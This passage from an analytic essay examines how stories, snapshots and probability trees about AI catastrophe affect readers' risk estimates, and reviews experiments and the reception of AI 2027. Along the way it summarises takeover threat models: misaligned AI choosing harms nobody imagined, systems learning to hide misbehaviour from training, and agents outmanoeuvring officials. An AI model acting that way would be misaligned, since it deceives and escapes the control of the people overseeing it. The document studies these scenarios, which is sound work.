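Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would happen once every 50 years on average and do $50 billion of damage. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it would miss $700 million of that on average.

The total leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined, however many stories the writers produce. The result therefore resembles a probability tree that keeps gaining named branches but has no branch for "everything else". Carpenter and colleagues admit that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate what they have still not imagined.

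Carpenter and colleagues also consider stories that exaggerate the danger. An alarming story could push the estimated loss past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to balance it. Independent underwriters could prevent the false alarm by giving the story a very low probability. They do so in the model because Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters become more sceptical as the exaggeration grows. The model also assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero.

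The Istanbul result is a reason to doubt that scepticism comes so easily, because those forecasters responded to a detail that somebody else had written. Underwriters may do better, because they price risks for a living and lose money when they get them wrong. Still, having someone other than the author judge a scenario removes only the author's attachment to the story, not the effect of reading a good one.

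A very detailed story also leaves the underwriters unsure what to price, since the chance of a caesium bomb at that corner of Atlanta at that hour is practically zero. If they price any similar attack instead, their estimates for Atlanta and Chicago may each cover every such bomb in an American city. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that probabilities can be added only if the events don't overlap, but specific stories make it easy to count the same attack twice.

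Detail is more useful for the other half of the underwriters' work. An insurer that knows where the bomb went off and which way the wind blew can look up which of the affected buildings and workers it covers. Detail can also show where someone could have intervened. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Carpenter and colleagues add a rule under which security agencies would check laboratories after a suspicious request to the AI system. A snapshot that described only the deaths would not suggest such a rule.

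Carpenter and colleagues have modelled this process for AI but not tried it, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to run it. They also point out that a misaligned AI system might avoid the harms people have imagined and choose others, so some stories should stay secret. Outsiders could not then check the estimates for those stories.

### Using forecasts to choose the stories

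In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use forecasts to decide which futures officials should plan for. Large language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked the work.

They distrust exact dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because nobody has a record of predicting it correctly and partly because forecasts depend so much on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions sound alike, but full automation also requires employers to use the machines. Sarma and colleagues report that even for a single definition, changing how a survey asks the question can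 shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

They advise officials to treat forecasts as a way to structure scenarios, as military planners do. Those planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues sort experts' views on AGI into three broad positions:

- Larger versions of today's systems, with AI helping to do the research, will reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
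- AGI is plausible within a few decades but needs new methods.
- Whenever AGI arrives, it will change the economy slowly.

They regard *AI 2027* as the most detailed public account of the first position. Officials could write a story for each of the three positions and look for policies that would work in all of them. The choice of stories would then depend less on which future is most exciting to write about.

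The review by Sarma and colleagues brings together existing research and does not test whether officials who plan this way are better prepared. Its advice is to pick futures that are plausible, have serious consequences and demand preparation. One weakness of this advice is that if people take "plausible" to mean roughly "probable", as the 2025 experiment suggests, they may reject the surprising futures that most need a plan. Officials with a limited budget still have to choose between a scenario with a 3% chance and one with a 0.03% chance, even if both seem plausible.

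To address part of this problem, they also recommend asking forecasters conditional questions about different policies, because officials can learn little from a forecast of 20% about whether a particular action would change that figure. They want officials to decide in advance which events should make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

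In the running example, officials might consider a law that keeps power grids under human control. Suppose the imaginary reader puts the chance of AI control by the end of 2035 at 8% without the law and 6% with it. The story of the blocked ministers helps the officials see how the law could work, because ministers who could still cut the power would be harder to block. But the officials can't learn from the story whether the law would lower the risk by 2 percentage points or by 0.2, and they need that estimate to choose between the law and better safety testing.

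## Experiments that showed people AI risk material

Studies with about 15,000 participants in total have tested how people respond to talks, headlines, arguments and warnings about AI. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read the same AI future as a story, a snapshot or a probability tree. At best, the existing studies used material that resembles one of these formats, and most compared it with a text on another topic or with no text.

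### Before and after an hour on AI risk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

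The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| How much people had heard about AI risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
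| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour spent on something else. The audience also probably took the danger seriously already, since they chose to attend an event with that title, and their median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. In a 2023 survey, the median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5% on a nearly identical question that lacked the clause about unimpeded companies.

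Also, 40 people answered only the first poll. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second poll, the true rise was smaller. Those who stayed had just listened to Soares and may have felt some pressure to agree, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove.

The pattern in the table fits the idea that newcomers learn the most because the arguments are new to them. But Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had heard "before today", and people whose opinions had just shifted might well have concluded that they had known little. The event also combined a talk, objections and an audience discussion, so it doesn't match any single format, though the book's title is itself a snapshot.

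Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a similar before-and-after design online, with written material, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", affects readers' views. They gave 718 people neutral explanations of AI with or without such language, and found little or no difference on most questions. To check that a single sitting could change anybody's views, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms.

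After seeing the Doomsday packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the answers are if views changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive for a change in views on whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to the outcome in the running example.

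The result for safety testing is less secure than it looks. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to draw gloomier answers, some of the change came from the wording. Comparing the Doomsday readers with the 718 others would have removed this problem, but Hou and colleagues tested only whether the Doomsday group's change differed from zero.

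The packet is closer to a list of dangers without probabilities than to a story. It also presented several arguments at once, so the experiment cannot show whether people changed their minds because of one argument, the number of arguments or the alarming tone. One excerpt compares the power of future AI with that of nuclear weapons, and that comparison alone might have affected some readers.

### Headlines, dates and an imagined crisis

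Randomly assigning some people to read nothing removes several of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

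Headlines have little room to describe how a catastrophe would come about, so these experiments are the closest thing to a large test of endpoint snapshots. People who saw the catastrophic headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rise on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

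Someone who rates AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe may not think one is more likely, because they could still trust governments to prevent it. People rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixed the two judgements. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this after the first experiment and later added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and the size of the impact.

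Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, and found no consistent evidence for it. They report that the catastrophic headlines had inconsistent effects on how likely people thought present harms were, but they don't report the headlines' effect on the perceived likelihood of a catastrophe. Across the groups in the third experiment, people rated catastrophes as less likely than either present harms or benefits.

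The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast matters. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date. Each dated forecast described jobs at one point in time and did not mention an AI takeover.

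According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts together increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but earlier dates generally did not increase it more than later ones. The forecasts also did not change support for policies such as a universal basic income. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. This explanation is a guess, and a significant result for only one date does not show that its effect differed from those of the other dates.

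People also barely changed their own forecasts of when automation would arrive. So an author who moves the handover from 2040 to 2030 to make it feel urgent may gain little, at least with readers who already have views about the date.

In a much smaller randomised test, a researcher studying AI arms races recruited 42 people from the Telegram channel of an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half imagined they were the US president and had just learned that China was about to hand control of its systems, including its military, to a rapidly self-improving AI. They had to decide whether to order an immediate strike, and 38% of them said yes. All 42 participants estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation in the next 100 years.

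| Cooperation between the United States and China | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| A joint international project for most AI research | 13% | 20% |

The crisis resembles a causal-chain story that stops before its ending. It brought readers to the brink of war and raised their estimates of cooperation, which it never mentioned. Readers may have reasoned that such a scare would push both countries to negotiate, much as an incident in a story can remind readers of the response to it. But with about 21 people in each group, a few optimists could account for much of the difference between groups. The combined p-value for the four questions was 0.040, which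 would overstate the evidence if the test treated one person's four answers as independent. Participants both read the story and made a decision, so either might have affected their estimates.

### One text against another

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, came closest to comparing a story with other formats. *Effective AI Outreach* describes Wilson's pilot study, in which 100 Americans (80 from a paid survey site and 20 friends and family) each read one of four short texts. They then reported how the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulation, from −1 (less) to 3 (much more).

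| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation | Average time on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried about AI | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1 min 37 s |
| AI takes its goals too literally | 1.24 | 1.60 | 3 min 5 s |
| An eight-year-old must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company | 1.36 | 1.60 | 3 min 11 s |
| Story of a gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4 min 11 s |

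In the story from Wilson's appendix, companies keep training away the misbehaviour they can see, AI systems learn to avoid getting caught, and competition prevents anyone from slowing down. By the end, the AI systems hold essentially all the power. It is a causal-chain story, although it has no named characters or dates.

The story had the highest scores, but if all four texts worked equally well, chance would still produce differences this large about 18% of the time for concern and 40% of the time for regulation. The story also took longest to read and made different claims from the other texts, so even clearly higher scores would not have shown that the story form was responsible.

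Wilson asked people to judge how much a text had just changed them, and offered one answer for "less" and three for "more". Both features make it easy to please the researcher. The answers also measure concern, which can rise while the probability people assign stays the same.

AI experts were harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. The reading closest to a causal-chain story was a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay about the general dangers of technology, and a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement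 with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no significant effect and no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. That is more than twice the effect that the satellite story in *The As-If Machine* had on closeness. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that a short text rarely changes. The results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Vividness put off at least one expert, who objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

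### Arguments with and without objections

Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

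*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents its arguments as short chains of claims. One is that competition can lead everyone to an outcome nobody wants, and that AI will intensify competition. This format is closest to Carlsmith's list of steps with the probabilities removed.

In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often still called the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split this lopsided would occur in about one in 80 polls. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from two later polls, and estimates rose overall.

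Support theory predicts this reversal, because counterarguments spell out ways that no catastrophe happens. But AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly giving counterarguments to half of one group, and other things may have changed between polls. A reader commented that each objection could come with a reply, which might cancel the objection's effect. An author of AI scenarios similarly has to choose whether to show how the ministers might win and, if so, whether to show how the agents would respond.

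In the largest poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise for genuine arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. A gap as large as 100 people to 75 would occur by chance about 6% of the time if people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, saying only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was third worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Ratings of how compelling a text is may be a poor guide to whether it will change anyone's probability estimate, and the same may be true when readers call a scenario gripping or convincing.

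The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates. A commenter pointed out that it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example, which may have served as an anchor. Readers' average estimate beforehand was 24%, so a reader near that average who trusted the 5% figure would lower their estimate. Each argument had about 45 readers, so the ranking is too noisy to prove that anchoring was the cause. A probability tree presented with an 8% estimate could likewise lower one reader's estimate and raise another's before either has looked at the branches.

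### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts also varied whether people entered their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Button users gave substantially lower probabilities before reading anything. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with Grace, suspects that buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

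The wording of the question can have a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of low probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the drop surprised the team, and guessed that experts would be less affected because most of them already had views.

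Nothing in this literature suggests that a story or a snapshot can change estimates by a factor that large. If two studies used different response formats, a difference between their results is therefore almost no evidence about the texts people read.

Two of the questions in these studies were also conditional. AI Impacts asked what would happen if humanity developed very advanced AI, and Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that companies were largely unimpeded. Someone might answer 24% to the first question, think such AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and expect any catastrophe to follow by then. That person should put the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2035 at 12%, so quoting the 24% instead would double their estimate.

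### A request from 2020

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) proposed the missing experiment: studying the effects of presenting technological forecasts through different scenario techniques. It also suggests studying how much depends on the audience's prior exposure to the topic, the presenter's perceived intentions, and how plausible the presentation is. The paper's research agenda was developed with 15 experts, 12 of whom rated possible questions for importance. How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers averaged 4.54 out of 5, second only to how to validate forecasts.

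Two later studies are similar, but Li and colleagues asked their two groups different questions, and *The As-If Machine* measured closeness instead of likelihood.

### An experiment with the handover story

The running example is short enough to test in all three formats. But the story may introduce readers to a route they hadn't considered, and a printed tree shows them the author's total. Researchers could separate these effects from the effect of format by randomly assigning people to seven groups.

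| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| No text | Only the questions |
| Snapshot | AI systems control public money, the police and the armed forces at the end of 2035 |
| Snapshot and claims | The snapshot, then the handover story's claims in jumbled order, each as something that might happen |
| Story | The handover story |
| Snapshot and total | The snapshot, then the author's estimate of 8% |
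| Tree | The 8% and its four branches |
| Story, reverse questions | The handover story, with the two main questions in the opposite order |

Comparing the story with the snapshot and claims would isolate the effect of linking the same claims into a sequence. Comparing the tree with the snapshot and total would isolate the effect of dividing the 8% into branches.

The researchers would ask everybody to imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. For the outcome question, people would estimate how many of these have AI systems in control by the end of 2035 *by any route, including routes the text does not mention*. For the story question, they would estimate how many include *all* of the handover, the unnoticed goals and the blocked ministers. Six groups would answer the outcome question first. The last group would start with the story question, so that the researchers could compare its answers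 with the snapshot group's outcome estimates, as Tversky and Kahneman did in Istanbul. People should be able to type decimals, in case they think the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

The researchers should ask people how much they already know about AI risk before the reading, to avoid the ambiguity in the Harvard study. After the probability questions, they should ask about worry and support for policies as separate questions. They should also ask how likely AI control *feels*, on an unnumbered slider, because people who have just read "8%" may simply type 80.

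A comprehension check would follow the estimates, so that it could not influence them. Readers would say whether the outcome question covered futures in which the handover never happens, and whether the author had presented the text as a forecast. They would also estimate how often the agents win if the first two steps have already happened. Someone who gives 200 in 1,000 for both this question and the whole story has probably answered a conditional question both times. The main analysis should still include everyone, because one text may be harder to follow than another, and excluding more people from one group can make randomly assigned groups differ. Hou and colleagues excluded about 10% of the people who read their neutral packets for failing a reading test, but only 3% of the Doomsday readers.

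The competing explanations predict different answers:

| If this explanation is right | The researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Readers anchor on the last step of the story | Story estimates pulled towards readers' own figures for the last step, and higher on average than the snapshot group's outcome estimates |
| Readers had overlooked the handover | Outcome estimates that rise as much after the jumbled claims as after the story, mostly among people who knew little |
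| Easily pictured events seem likelier | Outcome estimates that rise more after the story, but only among readers who found it easy to picture |
| Assuming that a story is true makes it seem likelier | The same rise even among readers who found the story hard to picture |
| Readers mistake the story for the only route | Outcome estimates below those of the group that read the jumbled claims, and close to readers' own story estimates |
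| Small branches make the total feel small | Lower slider ratings for the tree than for the snapshot and total |
| People want to please the researcher | Higher estimates in every group that reads about AI control, by similar amounts |

More than one explanation could be right, and some of their predictions overlap. Testing the predictions about picturing the events also requires asking readers how easily they could imagine them.

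The researchers would need about 580 people in each group, or 4,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, using a strict significance threshold because there are several comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment. Some people would probably type very large numbers, so the analysis should use ranks or logarithms to keep a few extreme answers from distorting the averages. Asking the outcome question again a day later would show whether people remember the story longer than the tree's figures, as Graeber and colleagues' work suggests they might.

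Such an experiment would show which format changes readers' estimates, and perhaps why, but not which group's estimates are more accurate. A companion experiment could use the same formats for several dozen questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a particular finance ministry will let AI agents approve payments without a human signature. The researchers could then compare the groups' Brier scores to see whether people who read stories forecast better or worse than people who read snapshots or trees.

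## How readers took AI 2027 and other published scenarios

Nobody has tested experimentally whether the format of a published scenario changes how plausible readers find it. News stories, reviews and replies show how particular people understood *AI 2027*. They can't show how common any reading was, because people who comment online aren't a representative sample of readers. For example, readers who found the scenario dull and stopped reading are unlikely to have commented.

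### A dated story with its research attached

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Its chapters have dates for headings, starting with "Mid 2025", and late in the story it splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. Footnotes hold caveats and definitions. Separate papers on the same website cover when AI might automate coding, how fast progress would go after that, and what goals AI systems might have. The story follows a single timetable, so readers who want a range of dates have to look in those papers.

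The AI 2027 team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, then rewrote the text in a livelier style.

AI 2027 is so concrete partly because its writers found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They also thought that working through the whole picture would turn up questions they had missed, and that specific claims would let people judge years later who had been right. They planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. AI 2027 concedes that the task is like predicting how a third world war would go, but points out that the US military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan.

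In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team chose what seemed most likely on the large questions, such as whether AI would turn out misaligned. To make the story concrete, they then forced themselves to fill in details they thought unlikely. For example, AI systems in the story come to value, for their own sake, things that help with almost any goal. Lifland recalls giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. By the conjunction rule, the whole story can be no more likely than that.

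*AI 2027* also made a broader claim. In the introduction to *AI 2040*, published a year later, the AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* as a prediction that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Far more futures fit that prediction than fit the two endings, so a reader who rejects the biological weapons in the race ending has not yet given a reason to reject the broader claim.

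### The year in the title

Readers most clearly misread the date. Ross Douthat, introducing Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* podcast Interesting Times, told listeners that the forecast suggested "some kind of machine god" might be with us by 2027. A 2025 roundup in The Week, *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, put the same year in its headline. The most extreme example is the business magazine *Inc*'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opens by stating that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills humanity in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

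Alexander had tried to prevent this when the scenario came out, in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. He suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly.

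According to a history the AI Futures Project has since published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2027 from December 2022 until February 2025, so the title matched his forecast for most of the time the team was writing. Lifland's median was 2031 when the scenario came out. The team added its clarifying note to the foreword in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

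An invented forecast shows how the modal year and the median year can differ:

| Year of arrival | Chance of arriving in that period | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, because every other year has a probability below 20%. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster thinks it more likely than not that artificial general intelligence won't arrive by the end of 2028, but could still honestly put 2027 in a title.

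The median falls later than the mode because the technology could arrive decades from now but cannot arrive in the past, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates. Real forecasts can be more lopsided than the invented one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI would become so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. Lifland gave a 10% chance of this happening by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Kokotajlo gave the same probabilities for January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030.

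### How newspapers reported the changes of date

Someone who confuses the mode with the median can also see a delay that never happened. If the invented forecaster publishes 2027 as the most likely year, and a year later publishes 2029 as the median without having changed any beliefs, a reporter who compares the two dates will say that the forecast has slipped by two years.

Something similar happened in January 2026, but this time the forecasts really had moved. The table shows the date by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave a 50% chance that AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all mental work. The figures for April 2026 are approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a shift of about a year and a half for both.

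| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years between the first two dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a similar delay of about three years, but got it by comparing the old mode with a newer central estimate. The *Guardian* made the same comparison in a story that the *Irish Examiner* carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Both articles gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A reader comparing that date with the title *AI 2027* would see a delay of seven years.

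The AI Futures Project objects that several outlets presented its website's default results as Kokotajlo's view, though they were based on Lifland's assumptions. But it concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently.

The *Guardian* reporter did note that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors expected longer timelines. Both articles also quote Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". Anyone who read the *Guardian* story to the end would have seen the correction, but the headline was about a delayed destruction of humanity, and the update had given no date for that.

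In November 2026 the forecasts jumped the other way. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

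The team included the condition about a slowdown in its text but left it out of its headline, where it wrote that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "after all" could also lead readers to think that the team had predicted 2027 from the start, a misunderstanding it had spent January correcting.

Some reporters kept the qualifications. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, included the condition and stressed that METR's estimate of AI's contribution was a guess. But according to the page's summary line, the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved five months earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast actually moved by a year or more, from an even chance before 2029 to a probable arrival in 2027. Five months is how far ahead of the *AI 2027* timetable Lifland and colleagues think the AI-driven speed-up is running. The headline of Croxton's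 *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), on the website Defense One, keeps the hedges "may" and "as soon as", but it is about superintelligence, a stage beyond the superhuman researcher.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several other forecast revisions from that week, including a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also has a section on sceptics. The people who revised their forecasts were responding to METR's measurements, so their new estimates are not evidence that a scenario persuaded them.

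### Grading the story

The AI 2027 team had promised that people would be able to check a concrete scenario, and in February 2026 two of its members did. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each number the scenario gave for 2025 with what happened and estimated that, overall, reality was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
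|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

In AI 2027, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin about 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32), in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% on preliminary analysis, which would move the start to about August 2027. By August 2026 the team's estimate was 70–90%.

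AI 2027's grade depends on how its predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the 65% grade mostly reflected things like test scores and data-centre construction. On the measure closest to the plot, how much AI speeds up software research, progress had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A co-author of the scenario replied that the leading labs' revenue had since risen above the prediction.

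That exchange looks different after November. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at roughly 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. AI alone would then account for a pace of about 1.7 times the old one (0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7), which Lifland and colleagues place five months ahead of the scenario. The figure is uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the team's own forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%. The part of the scenario that was furthest behind in one grading may have been ahead nine months later.

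Graders also have to decide which details count. A detail the authors thought only 10% likely hardly counts against them if it doesn't happen. The qualitative predictions required judgement too, and the authors graded these themselves. In the scenario, people give coding agents instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't think this had happened much, but considered the spirit of the prediction correct because people were using agents more independently. A forecaster who had put a probability on each claim could have received a Brier score without such judgement. But nobody in February 2026 could have graded a bare statement that AI will take control by 2035.

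### Fast progress and the ending

A single forecast is hard to judge without others to compare it with. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from 18 months of AI progress, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress.

Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could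 take several years.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but notes that its dates were the most likely ones. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If Alexander was right that the story was at the fast end of what the team expected, progress at 70–90% of its pace doesn't count against it, since most outcomes should have been slower.

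In a survey of forecasts for 2025, people expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much because of the overshoot. It also describes a disagreement that benchmark scores cannot settle, in which two people expect the same scores but give very different dates for human-level AI because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

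The predictions that have resolved so far concern money, computing power, test results and the usefulness of AI agents, so neither the pace figures nor Todd's scores test the story's ending. The race ending also requires AI systems to acquire hostile goals, hide them and be able to kill billions of people, which is the step Kaveh found too thin. Similarly, in the running example, if fast progress persuades the imaginary reader to raise the chance of a handover by 2030 from 50% to 80%, the probability of the whole handover story rises from 3% to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 4.8%. The 0.2 stays the same because the reader has learned nothing about whether the agents would beat the ministers.

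Fast progress could affect the later steps in one way, by giving testers less time to find the agents' unintended goals, so the 0.3 might reasonably go up as well. But that would be an argument about testing, and the reader would have to find it convincing on its own merits. Good revenue forecasts are only weak evidence that the same authors understand what AI systems will want.

### Too much like fiction, or too little feeling

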